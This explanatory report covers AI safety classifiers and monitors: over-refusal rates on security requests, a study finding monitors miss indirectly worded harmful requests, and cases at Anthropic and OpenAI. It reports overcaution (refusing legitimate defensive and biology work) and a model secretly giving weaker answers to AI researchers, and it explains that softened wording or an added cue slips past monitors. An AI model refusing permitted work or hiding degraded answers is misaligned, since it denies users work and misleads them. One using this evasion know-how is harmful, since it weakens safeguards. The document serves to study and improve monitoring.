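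The models refused 12.2% of the requests. They refused 30.5% of those containing one of eleven words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", which is 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for the others. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary for general readers, Campbell (2026) calls vocabulary the strongest signal in the data. Refusal rates also varied by task, from 43.8% for making systems more secure to zero for analysing logs.

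Yet vocabulary explains only a small part of the refusals. The three percentages imply that only about 5% of the requests, or roughly 120, contained one of the words, and these accounted for 37 of the 291 refusals. Even if the models had refused those requests no more often than the others, about 268 refusals would have remained. Campbell and colleagues' prediction test supports this. The word list combined with users' statements that they were authorised predicted refusals with an AUC of 0.572, and the type of task had an AUC of 0.569, both close to chance. An embedding, which is a numerical summary of the whole request, reached 0.827. The models were therefore responding to something broader than the eleven words, but the test doesn't identify it.

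Statements of authorisation seem to have made refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of the requests in which users claimed authorisation, for example by saying they were on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues had such requests rewritten without the statement, refusals fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence of the statement's effect than comparing different requests, although rewriting can change other things too.

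The method of counting refusals may have inflated the effect of attack vocabulary. Software searched the answers for phrases typical of refusals, including "potentially harmful", which a helpful answer about an exploit could also contain. In a check of 200 answers, the software counted 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. The software could itself be relying on a proxy for refusal, and so be more likely to count an answer as a refusal when it is about attacks.

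### Blunt wording and seven safety monitors

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* examines a cue that mostly causes misses. Its monitors are classifiers that check requests before a language model answers them. Catching a request that the model would refuse anyway adds little, so the study counts each monitor's catches only among requests that the model would answer.

The researchers took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of each, which differ only in how openly they state the aim. The original served as one version, and a language model wrote the other two. That model and a second one checked that the meaning had stayed the same, and two people confirmed this for 97% and 100% of a sample of 100.

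The researchers sent each version to Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT eight times and counted it as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests in the blunt version but answered them in a softer one. For 86% of these, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful when judged against the original request, so most of the softer versions were not simply milder questions.

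The researchers tested seven monitors: four language models trained or instructed to judge text, two probes on Gemma's activations, and Latent Guard, which compares a request's activations with those of known harmful and harmless requests. They set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat. The table shows the share of indirect requests each monitor caught, separately for those Gemma refused and those it answered.

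| Monitor | Caught when Gemma refused | Caught when Gemma answered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |

These ratios alone don't show that wording is the cause, because Gemma refused and answered different requests. It might have answered the less serious ones, which the monitors might reasonably flag less often. To check this, the researchers divided the requests into eight categories of harm. For the four text-based monitors combined, the ratio stayed above 1 in every category, ranging from 1.13 to 1.88.

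Comparing differently worded versions of the same request gives stronger evidence. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions but only 15% of the indirect ones, and Qwen3Guard's rate fell from 99% to 40%. Gpt-oss-safeguard was the least sensitive to wording, with a drop from 76% to 59%, but its results were also less stable, changing between identical runs for 17% to 25% of requests.

The study also found that Qwen3Guard flagged 1.4% of 2,000 harmless requests in their original wording and 0.6% in indirect wording. Bluntness therefore had little effect on its false flags but a large effect on its misses, so an operator would not have found this cue by sorting false flags.

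The choice of harmless prompts could also have affected the results, so the researchers replaced WildChat with LMSYS-Chat and reset every threshold at 1%. The next table shows the ratios for indirect requests and how many of the 344 softened requests got past each monitor and received an answer from Gemma.

| Monitor | Ratio, WildChat | Ratio, LMSYS-Chat | Missed, WildChat | Missed, LMSYS-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
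| Llama Guard 3 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 321 | 330 |
| Linear probe | 3.2 | 8.1 | 270 | 326 |
| Attention probe | 3.2 | 11.3 | 259 | 328 |
| Latent Guard | 2.8 | 3.1 | 261 | 283 |
| Qwen3Guard | 2.1 | 5.0 | 245 | 330 |
| WildGuard | 1.4 | 1.8 | 177 | 258 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 1.1 | 1.2 | 162 | 270 |

Every ratio rose, and the attention probe's more than tripled, although neither the probe nor the harmful requests had changed. The monitors flag LMSYS-Chat prompts more readily, so keeping the FPR at 1% required stricter thresholds, which flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat. The choice of harmless prompts affected the size of the main finding but not whether it held.

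Combining monitors helped little because they tended to miss the same requests. When a flag from either monitor counted and each pair was allowed an overall false positive rate of 1%, no pair did better than the best single monitor. Results were similar for a second language model, Qwen3-32B, although gpt-oss-safeguard's ratio for indirect requests was 1.0.

The study covers only single requests in English, and language models wrote most of the versions. In a sample, people agreed that the indirect version was the least explicit 83% to 88% of the time, but they put all three versions in the intended order only 33% to 38% of the time. The contrast between indirect and blunt is therefore better established than the steps between them. Bluntness may also be partly legitimate evidence of harmful intent. A novelist and a thief could both ask the indirect version of a question, but few novelists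 would ask for a foolproof plan to rob someone. A monitor that sees only the text may therefore be right to rate the indirect version as less likely to be harmful, although it will still miss the request when it comes from a thief.

### Changing the suspected feature inside the model

The final test changes the classifier's internal activations and leaves the text alone. In the same study, researchers measured the average difference in Qwen3Guard's activations between indirect and blunt versions of a request, then added that difference while the classifier read indirect requests that Gemma had answered. The share flagged rose from 26% to 100%. Random changes of the same size left it between 26% and 28%, so disturbing the activations was not enough by itself to cause the rise.

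The added difference might have contained information about harm as well as bluntness. When the researchers removed the part that matched the guard's main internal measure of harm, the share of requests flagged still reached 85%. When they instead calculated the difference from harmless requests only, the share flagged reached 96%. Both results suggest that the guard treats bluntness itself as a sign of danger. The researchers say this is consistent with their other findings but does not prove them, because they altered only one guard in one way, and information about harm may be spread over other parts of its activations.

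This test is less informative for a linear probe because the probe's score is a weighted sum of activations. Anyone who knows the weights can calculate how a given change to the activations will affect the score without running the experiment. Only matched text can show whether real text ever produces such a change.

A negative result is ambiguous too. If altering the suspected feature leaves the score unchanged, the researchers may have located the feature incorrectly, or the classifier may use several interchangeable features. *Position* discusses a related case in which researchers alter a feature that a probe detects and the model's behaviour doesn't change. The feature can still be useful for detection, but there is less reason to think it causes the behaviour.

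Even a clear positive result doesn't measure how often the cue occurs. Qwen3Guard's dependence on bluntness would matter a great deal if most real harmful requests were indirect, but little if nearly all were blunt. To find out, an operator has to read a sample of live conversations that includes unflagged ones.

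## How can a classifier that fires on the wrong thing be corrected?

If a classifier fires on a harmless topic, an operator can cut the false flags within minutes by raising the threshold. However, this also removes some true flags, and the topic still raises the classifier's score.

### Why a higher threshold is a poor repair

In the innocent-topic example, a topic that made up 2% of a million conversations caused 1,000 of the 1,098 false flags. The table compares raising the threshold with repairing the classifier. The effect of the higher threshold is invented. After the repair in the last row, the classifier flags 0.1% of harmless conversations on the topic instead of 5%, and nothing else changes.

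| | Harmful conversations caught, of 100 | False flags on the topic | Other false flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 90 | 1,000 | 98 | 7.6% |
| Higher threshold | 50 | 200 | 20 | 19% |
| Response to the topic repaired | 90 | 20 | 98 | 43% |

Raising the threshold more than doubles the positive predictive value (PPV), but the classifier then misses half of the harmful conversations, and the topic still causes 91% of the false flags. The repair increases the PPV to 43%, assuming sensitivity stays at 90%.

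Changing the threshold can't correct a classifier that responds to an unrelated cue, because the scores stay in the same order. Suppose a classifier starts every conversation at −3, adds 4 for real evidence of harm, adds some amount for the unrelated cue, and flags any total above 0.

| Conversation | Total if the cue adds 5 | Total if the cue adds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no cue | −3 | −3 |
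| Harmless, with cue | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful, no cue | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful, with cue | 6 | 2 |

When the cue adds 5, any threshold that lets through the harmless conversation with the cue also misses the harmful one without it. The original threshold classifies all four conversations correctly if the cue adds only 1.

A higher threshold is still a reasonable stopgap while the operator works on a better fix, especially if a false flag does a lot of damage.

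### Redefining the target condition

Sometimes the classifier has learned its labels well and the labels are at fault. If the written rule covers all questions about dangerous pathogens, a question about how a vaccine works is a true positive by that rule. More training data labeled by the same rule would only teach the classifier to flag such questions more reliably. The operator has to rewrite the rule, relabel the examples and train again.

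Anthropic writes a plain-language list of what a classifier should allow and block, which it calls a constitution, and uses it to generate training examples. In Anthropic's example rules, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) divides cybersecurity requests into three levels. Low-risk dual-use requests are legitimate or educational but could conceivably support an attack. High-risk dual-use requests involve techniques such as complex exploitation or large-scale scanning. Harmful actions include stealing credentials or data from someone else's systems. Even with clear definitions, some requests are ambiguous. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer fixing a program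 or an attacker planning to exploit it.

A broader definition of a correct flag can raise the measured PPV even if the classifier still flags the same users, so the operator should score the old and new versions of the classifier against the same definition.

### Retraining on harmless examples that contain the cue

If the definition is sound, the classifier may have learned the wrong pattern from its training data. In the earlier example, the word "toxin" appeared in 950 of 1,000 harmful examples and 10 of 1,000 harmless ones, so a rule that flagged the word was right 97% of the time. If the operator adds 940 harmless examples that contain the word, such as questions about food poisoning or snake bites, the rule is right for only 1,940 of the 2,940 examples, or 66%. Never flagging anything would be just as accurate, so the classifier has to use other features of the text to do better.

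The word is still a weak clue that a request is harmful. It appears in 95% of the harmful examples and 49% of the harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio has fallen from 95 to 1.9. Adding harmful examples that lack the word would lower the ratio further and teach the classifier that a request can be dangerous without it, which protects sensitivity.

The added examples can teach the classifier a new misleading cue. If one language model writes all 940 in a neat textbook style, the classifier may learn that "toxin" in a textbook style is safe, and an attacker could imitate that style. Using examples from several sources reduces this risk. False flags from real conversations are the most useful examples, but an operator can collect them only if it stores conversations. Anthropic requires 30 days of storage for all traffic on its most capable models, partly to identify and reduce false positives,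 and says it won't use the data to train new Claude models.

Retraining also shifts the scores, because the new data has 1.94 harmless examples for each harmful one, while the original data had one. For a well-calibrated classifier, this change alone lowers z, the number from which the score is computed, by about 0.66 for every conversation. The old threshold therefore becomes stricter in effect, and if the operator keeps it, false flags will fall even if the classifier has learned nothing new about the word. The operator should reset the threshold before comparing the two versions.

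### Adding a second stage

An operator can leave a faulty classifier in place and have a better one check its flags. If the first stage passes on 10% of harmless conversations and the second flags 0.5% of those, the cascade's false positive rate (FPR) is:

10% × 0.5% = 0.05%

That is 500 false flags per million harmless conversations, compared with 100,000 if every first-stage flag led to a refusal.

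The operator has to measure the 0.5% on harmless conversations that the first stage passes on, since these are the ones most likely to look dangerous. Suppose the operator instead tests the second classifier alone on ordinary harmless traffic and finds that it flags 0.5%, or 5,000 per million. If the first stage passes on all 5,000 among its 100,000 conversations, the second stage wrongly flags 5% of what it receives. The cascade's FPR is then 0.5%, ten times what the operator expected.

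Sensitivity multiplies in the same way. If the first stage sends 95% of harmful conversations to the second, and the second flags 95% of those, the cascade catches about 90%.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea of classifying in layers to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for finding objects in images. The system's first layer used little compute and rejected the vast majority of negative examples, so only the ambiguous ones went on to layers that used more.

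The linear probe in Anthropic's production cascade needs so little extra computation that it can screen every exchange, because it reuses activations that the main model has already computed. For Google's Gemma models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token and a small separate classifier about 8 billion. The whole cascade uses roughly a fortieth of the computation of their earlier design, in which one large classifier screened everything. The reduction in computation leaves room for a stronger second stage.

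During the December 2025 trial, the probe sent 5.5% of all traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. So about 0.9% of the exchanges that reached the second stage, harmful or not, were flagged.

The larger classifier's score can't override the probe's by itself, because the final score gives the probe's z a weight of 0.55 and the classifier's 0.45. Suppose the system refuses when the combined z is above 0. If the probe gives a harmless science question a z of 6, the classifier's z has to be below about −7.3 for the system to answer. A z of −4, equivalent to a harm score of less than 2%, would not be enough.

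Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The probe's scores were also less closely correlated with the small classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, so combining the probe with a classifier corrected more errors. The researchers measured this correlation on attempts to obtain harmful information, so it is good evidence that the probe and classifier miss different harmful exchanges, but both could still wrongly flag the same harmless science question.

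### Requiring independent evidence

An operator can also require a different kind of evidence before acting on a flag. In the innocent-topic example, suppose an account's past activity looks suspicious in 60% of the correctly flagged cases and 3% of the wrongly flagged ones. Acting only on flags where past activity also looks suspicious leaves 54 true flags and 33 false ones, a PPV of 62%, but sensitivity falls from 90% to 54%. The operator might use this stricter rule for account suspensions and continue to trigger fallback on the flag alone.

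The second piece of evidence must not depend on the cue that triggered the flag. A question about toxins usually gets an answer about toxins, so if the classifier responds to the topic, a flag on the answer adds little to a flag on the question. The operator learns more from what an AI agent did with its tools, or from whether many new accounts sent the same request. When OpenAI's monitor flags a session in Codex, the company's coding agent, OpenAI examines further signals of potential harm and of the user's apparent intent, and people review certain high-risk cases.

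### Withdrawing the trigger

If no repair works, the operator can remove the trigger. The original classifier in the example catches 90 harmful conversations and makes 1,098 false flags, or about 12 per catch, which may be acceptable. But if other safeguards would stop 80 of those 90 conversations anyway, the trigger adds only 10 catches, with about 110 false flags for each.

The operator can turn off the action that a flag triggers but leave the classifier running. False flags then no longer affect users, and the operator can still collect data for a later repair. If an update caused the problem, going back to the previous version is often quicker, but it also loses any improvements the update made.

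### Claude Fable 5, from launch to September

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with broad classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model). Flagged requests went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said it had chosen cautious settings so that it could release the model quickly, and that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

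The rate varied widely around this average from user to user. Most requests about biology and chemistry fell back by design, so a biologist might have seen notices all day and a lawyer none. The average also counts sessions, so it isn't comparable with the 0.05% of queries that the weapons cascade flagged.

Reports of false flags came immediately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after launch, although the model answered it normally soon afterwards. The question is harmless, but Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. The classifier was therefore arguably applying the launch rules correctly, and the main fault was in how those rules defined what to block.

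Under another safeguard, Fable 5 gave a deliberately weaker answer, without telling the user, when a request appeared to be aimed at developing advanced language models. Researchers objected strongly, and within two days Anthropic apologised and switched to a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's reasoning that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because people can probe it to find its limits, whereas a hidden one can have a narrower target and very few false positives.

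Anthropic stopped secretly weakening answers but kept the trigger. Its reasoning suggests that the visible version may wrongly flag more people. But users who aren't told that their answer was weakened can't report a mistake, so nobody outside the company could have checked the claim of very few false positives.

On August 7, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten its biology classifier's constitution to detail the harmless uses it excludes, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now rarely trigger a fallback. Dual-use requests still do, so Anthropic says the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

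Fable 5.1 followed on September 1, along with a change to the cybersecurity safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also reports 85% fewer for medical and biology questions. The 85% figure probably refers to the August reduction, because a second cut of that size would leave only about 2% of the original fallbacks.

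Anthropic published much less about whether the classifiers still catch harmful requests. Its August announcement says only that it verified that the new biology classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, and gives no sensitivity figure. For cybersecurity, the launch announcement reports that Fable 5 complied with none of an outside partner's harmful single-message requests, but that test came before the September change.

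An 85% drop in flags doesn't by itself mean a higher PPV. If the traffic stays the same:

new PPV / old PPV = share of correct flags kept / share of all flags kept

After the August change, about 15% of all flags were kept. The table assumes 10,000 biology flags before the change, of which 100 were correct.

| | Correct flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 9,900 | 1.0% |
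| After, keeping all correct flags | 100 | 1,400 | 6.7% |
| After, keeping half | 50 | 1,450 | 3.3% |
| After, keeping 15% | 15 | 1,485 | 1.0% |
| After, keeping 5% | 5 | 1,495 | 0.3% |

If "generally" means anything like most of the time, the classifier kept far more than 15% of its correct flags, and its PPV rose. How many correct flags it lost matters more, and the higher PPV doesn't settle that. If the classifier had kept only half of its correct flags, its PPV would still have more than tripled, but 50 more harmful requests would have reached the stronger model.

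### Codex and the rerouted requests

OpenAI began rerouting some Codex requests when it released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own risk framework. A first classifier detects whether content concerns cybersecurity, and OpenAI set its threshold to catch at least 90% of such content. This classifier is meant to flag content by topic, because a flag only sends the content to a second model, which assigns it one of three risk levels.

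OpenAI tested the second model on deliberately difficult examples, including borderline cases and successful attacks that an earlier version had missed.

| Text judged | Share of high-risk or harmful items caught | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

Most of the flags were wrong in both tests. The FPR depends on what share of the test items were truly high-risk or harmful. The figures in the first row imply an FPR of 33% if that share was a fifth, and 15% if it was a tenth. Neither the FPR nor the precision carries over to ordinary programming requests. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous activity.

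OpenAI sent flagged traffic to the older, less capable GPT-5.2, at first without notifying most users. In the forum post *Ask HN* (2026), a paying user describes noticing a change in the answers on February 12, turning on logging and finding that GPT-5.2 had produced a response. The log didn't include the reason for the switch. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that false cybersecurity triggers were locking people out until they verified their identity.

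OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, acknowledges that the system may flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Affected users could report a mistake or verify their identity to regain access. Verification can help a wrongly flagged user, but it doesn't correct the classifier, which will make the same mistake with the next person. Anthropic's biology update, by contrast, reduced fallbacks for everyone, including people who would never apply for special access.

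OpenAI also planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests. This limits the damage from each error. If the classifier wrongly flags one of a developer's 200 requests, an account-level check can downgrade all 200, while a request-level check affects only the flagged one.

The arrangement with GPT-5.2 has ended for ChatGPT subscribers. According to a post in the forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*, OpenAI removed GPT-5.3-Codex from Codex on June 2. False flags remain a problem. OpenAI warns API customers using its newer cybersecurity models that it is still calibrating the safeguards, which differ from those in Codex, and that they may flag legitimate defensive work.

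In July, OpenAI rolled back a change to a different part of Codex, an automated reviewer called Guardian that checks the coding agent's actions by following written instructions. OpenAI changed those instructions in version 0.144.0 on July 9. Vaughan (2026), in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, reports that Guardian then treated ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. Four days later, version 0.144.2 restored the earlier instructions. The release note that Vaughan quotes confirms the rollback and attributes it to a "prompting regression", but does not give the number of false flags. The rollback is not evidence that OpenAI changed the classifier that rerouted requests.

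### Treating vetted users separately

Vetting splits users into two groups with different base rates. For simplicity, suppose that all 100 harmful conversations in the innocent-topic example are about the topic. Suppose also that a vetting programme admits the specialists who account for 15,000 of the 20,000 harmless conversations about it, and that one of the harmful conversations also comes from the admitted group.

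| Users | Harmful | Harmless | Base rate on the topic | PPV on the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before vetting | 100 | 20,000 | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Vetted | 1 | 15,000 | 0.007% | 0.1% |
| Not vetted | 99 | 5,000 | 1.9% | 26% |

The classifier has the same sensitivity and FPR in every row. Its flags on vetted users are almost always wrong, so the operator has good reason to raise the threshold for them or turn off blocking. Among everyone else, a flag is three times as likely to be right as before, because separating out the vetted users removed most of the innocent people who used to trigger it.

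Vetting will barely reduce false flags if few of the specialists apply or are admitted. OpenAI recognises that its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, may not suit everyone. Students and independent researchers may also find it harder than company employees to show that their work is legitimate.

Vetting someone for work in one field also gives little reason to trust them in another. Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers a version of Fable 5 that removed the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the cybersecurity ones. It has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals more permissive biology safeguards on several models. OpenAI's programme supports work such as penetration testing, in which people attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses.

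Vetted users still need monitoring despite their low base rate, because an account with fewer safeguards is more valuable to a thief and a malicious insider can pass an identity check. Under the ratio used earlier, in which a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff for acting is 0.1%, and vetted users' flags would be about at that cutoff. If the stronger access made each miss worse, the case for acting would be clearer. OpenAI keeps monitoring verified users and can remove their access if they often seek help with harmful actions.

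### Testing the repair

After any repair, the operator has to measure sensitivity and FPR again on fresh examples with and without the cue. The table shows invented flag rates for a good repair and two bad ones that would look successful if the operator counted only false flags.

| Conversations | Before | Good repair | Scores merely lowered | Overcorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with cue | 95% | 95% | 60% | 45% |
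| Harmful, no cue | 80% | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| Harmless, with cue | 5% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harmless, no cue | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.002% | 0.01% |

A repair that merely lowers the scores reduces every flag rate, just as raising the threshold would. An overcorrected classifier treats the cue as a sign of safety, so it misses harmful conversations that contain the cue. An attacker could then add the cue to avoid being flagged.

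Testing the repaired classifier on harmless conversations is manageable. If it wrongly flags 3 of 3,000 fresh harmless conversations on the topic, its FPR on such conversations is probably between 0.02% and 0.29%. If the other rates in the innocent-topic example are unchanged, that range gives a PPV of 37% to 47%, compared with the original 7.6%.

Showing that sensitivity has held is harder. Running both versions on the same harmful examples helps. Suppose there are 200 examples. Both versions catch 170, only the old one catches 10, only the new one catches 6, and neither catches the other 14. Measured sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 88%, but the true change could range from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 2.

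Even a small loss of recall can outweigh the benefit of a repair. The repair in the innocent-topic example removes 980 false flags per million conversations. If one miss counts as much as 999 false alarms, a single extra miss cancels that gain, and a 2-point loss causes two. The operator may be able to recover those two conversations by lowering the threshold, since the repaired classifier makes only 118 false flags instead of 1,098, but the lower threshold needs its own test.
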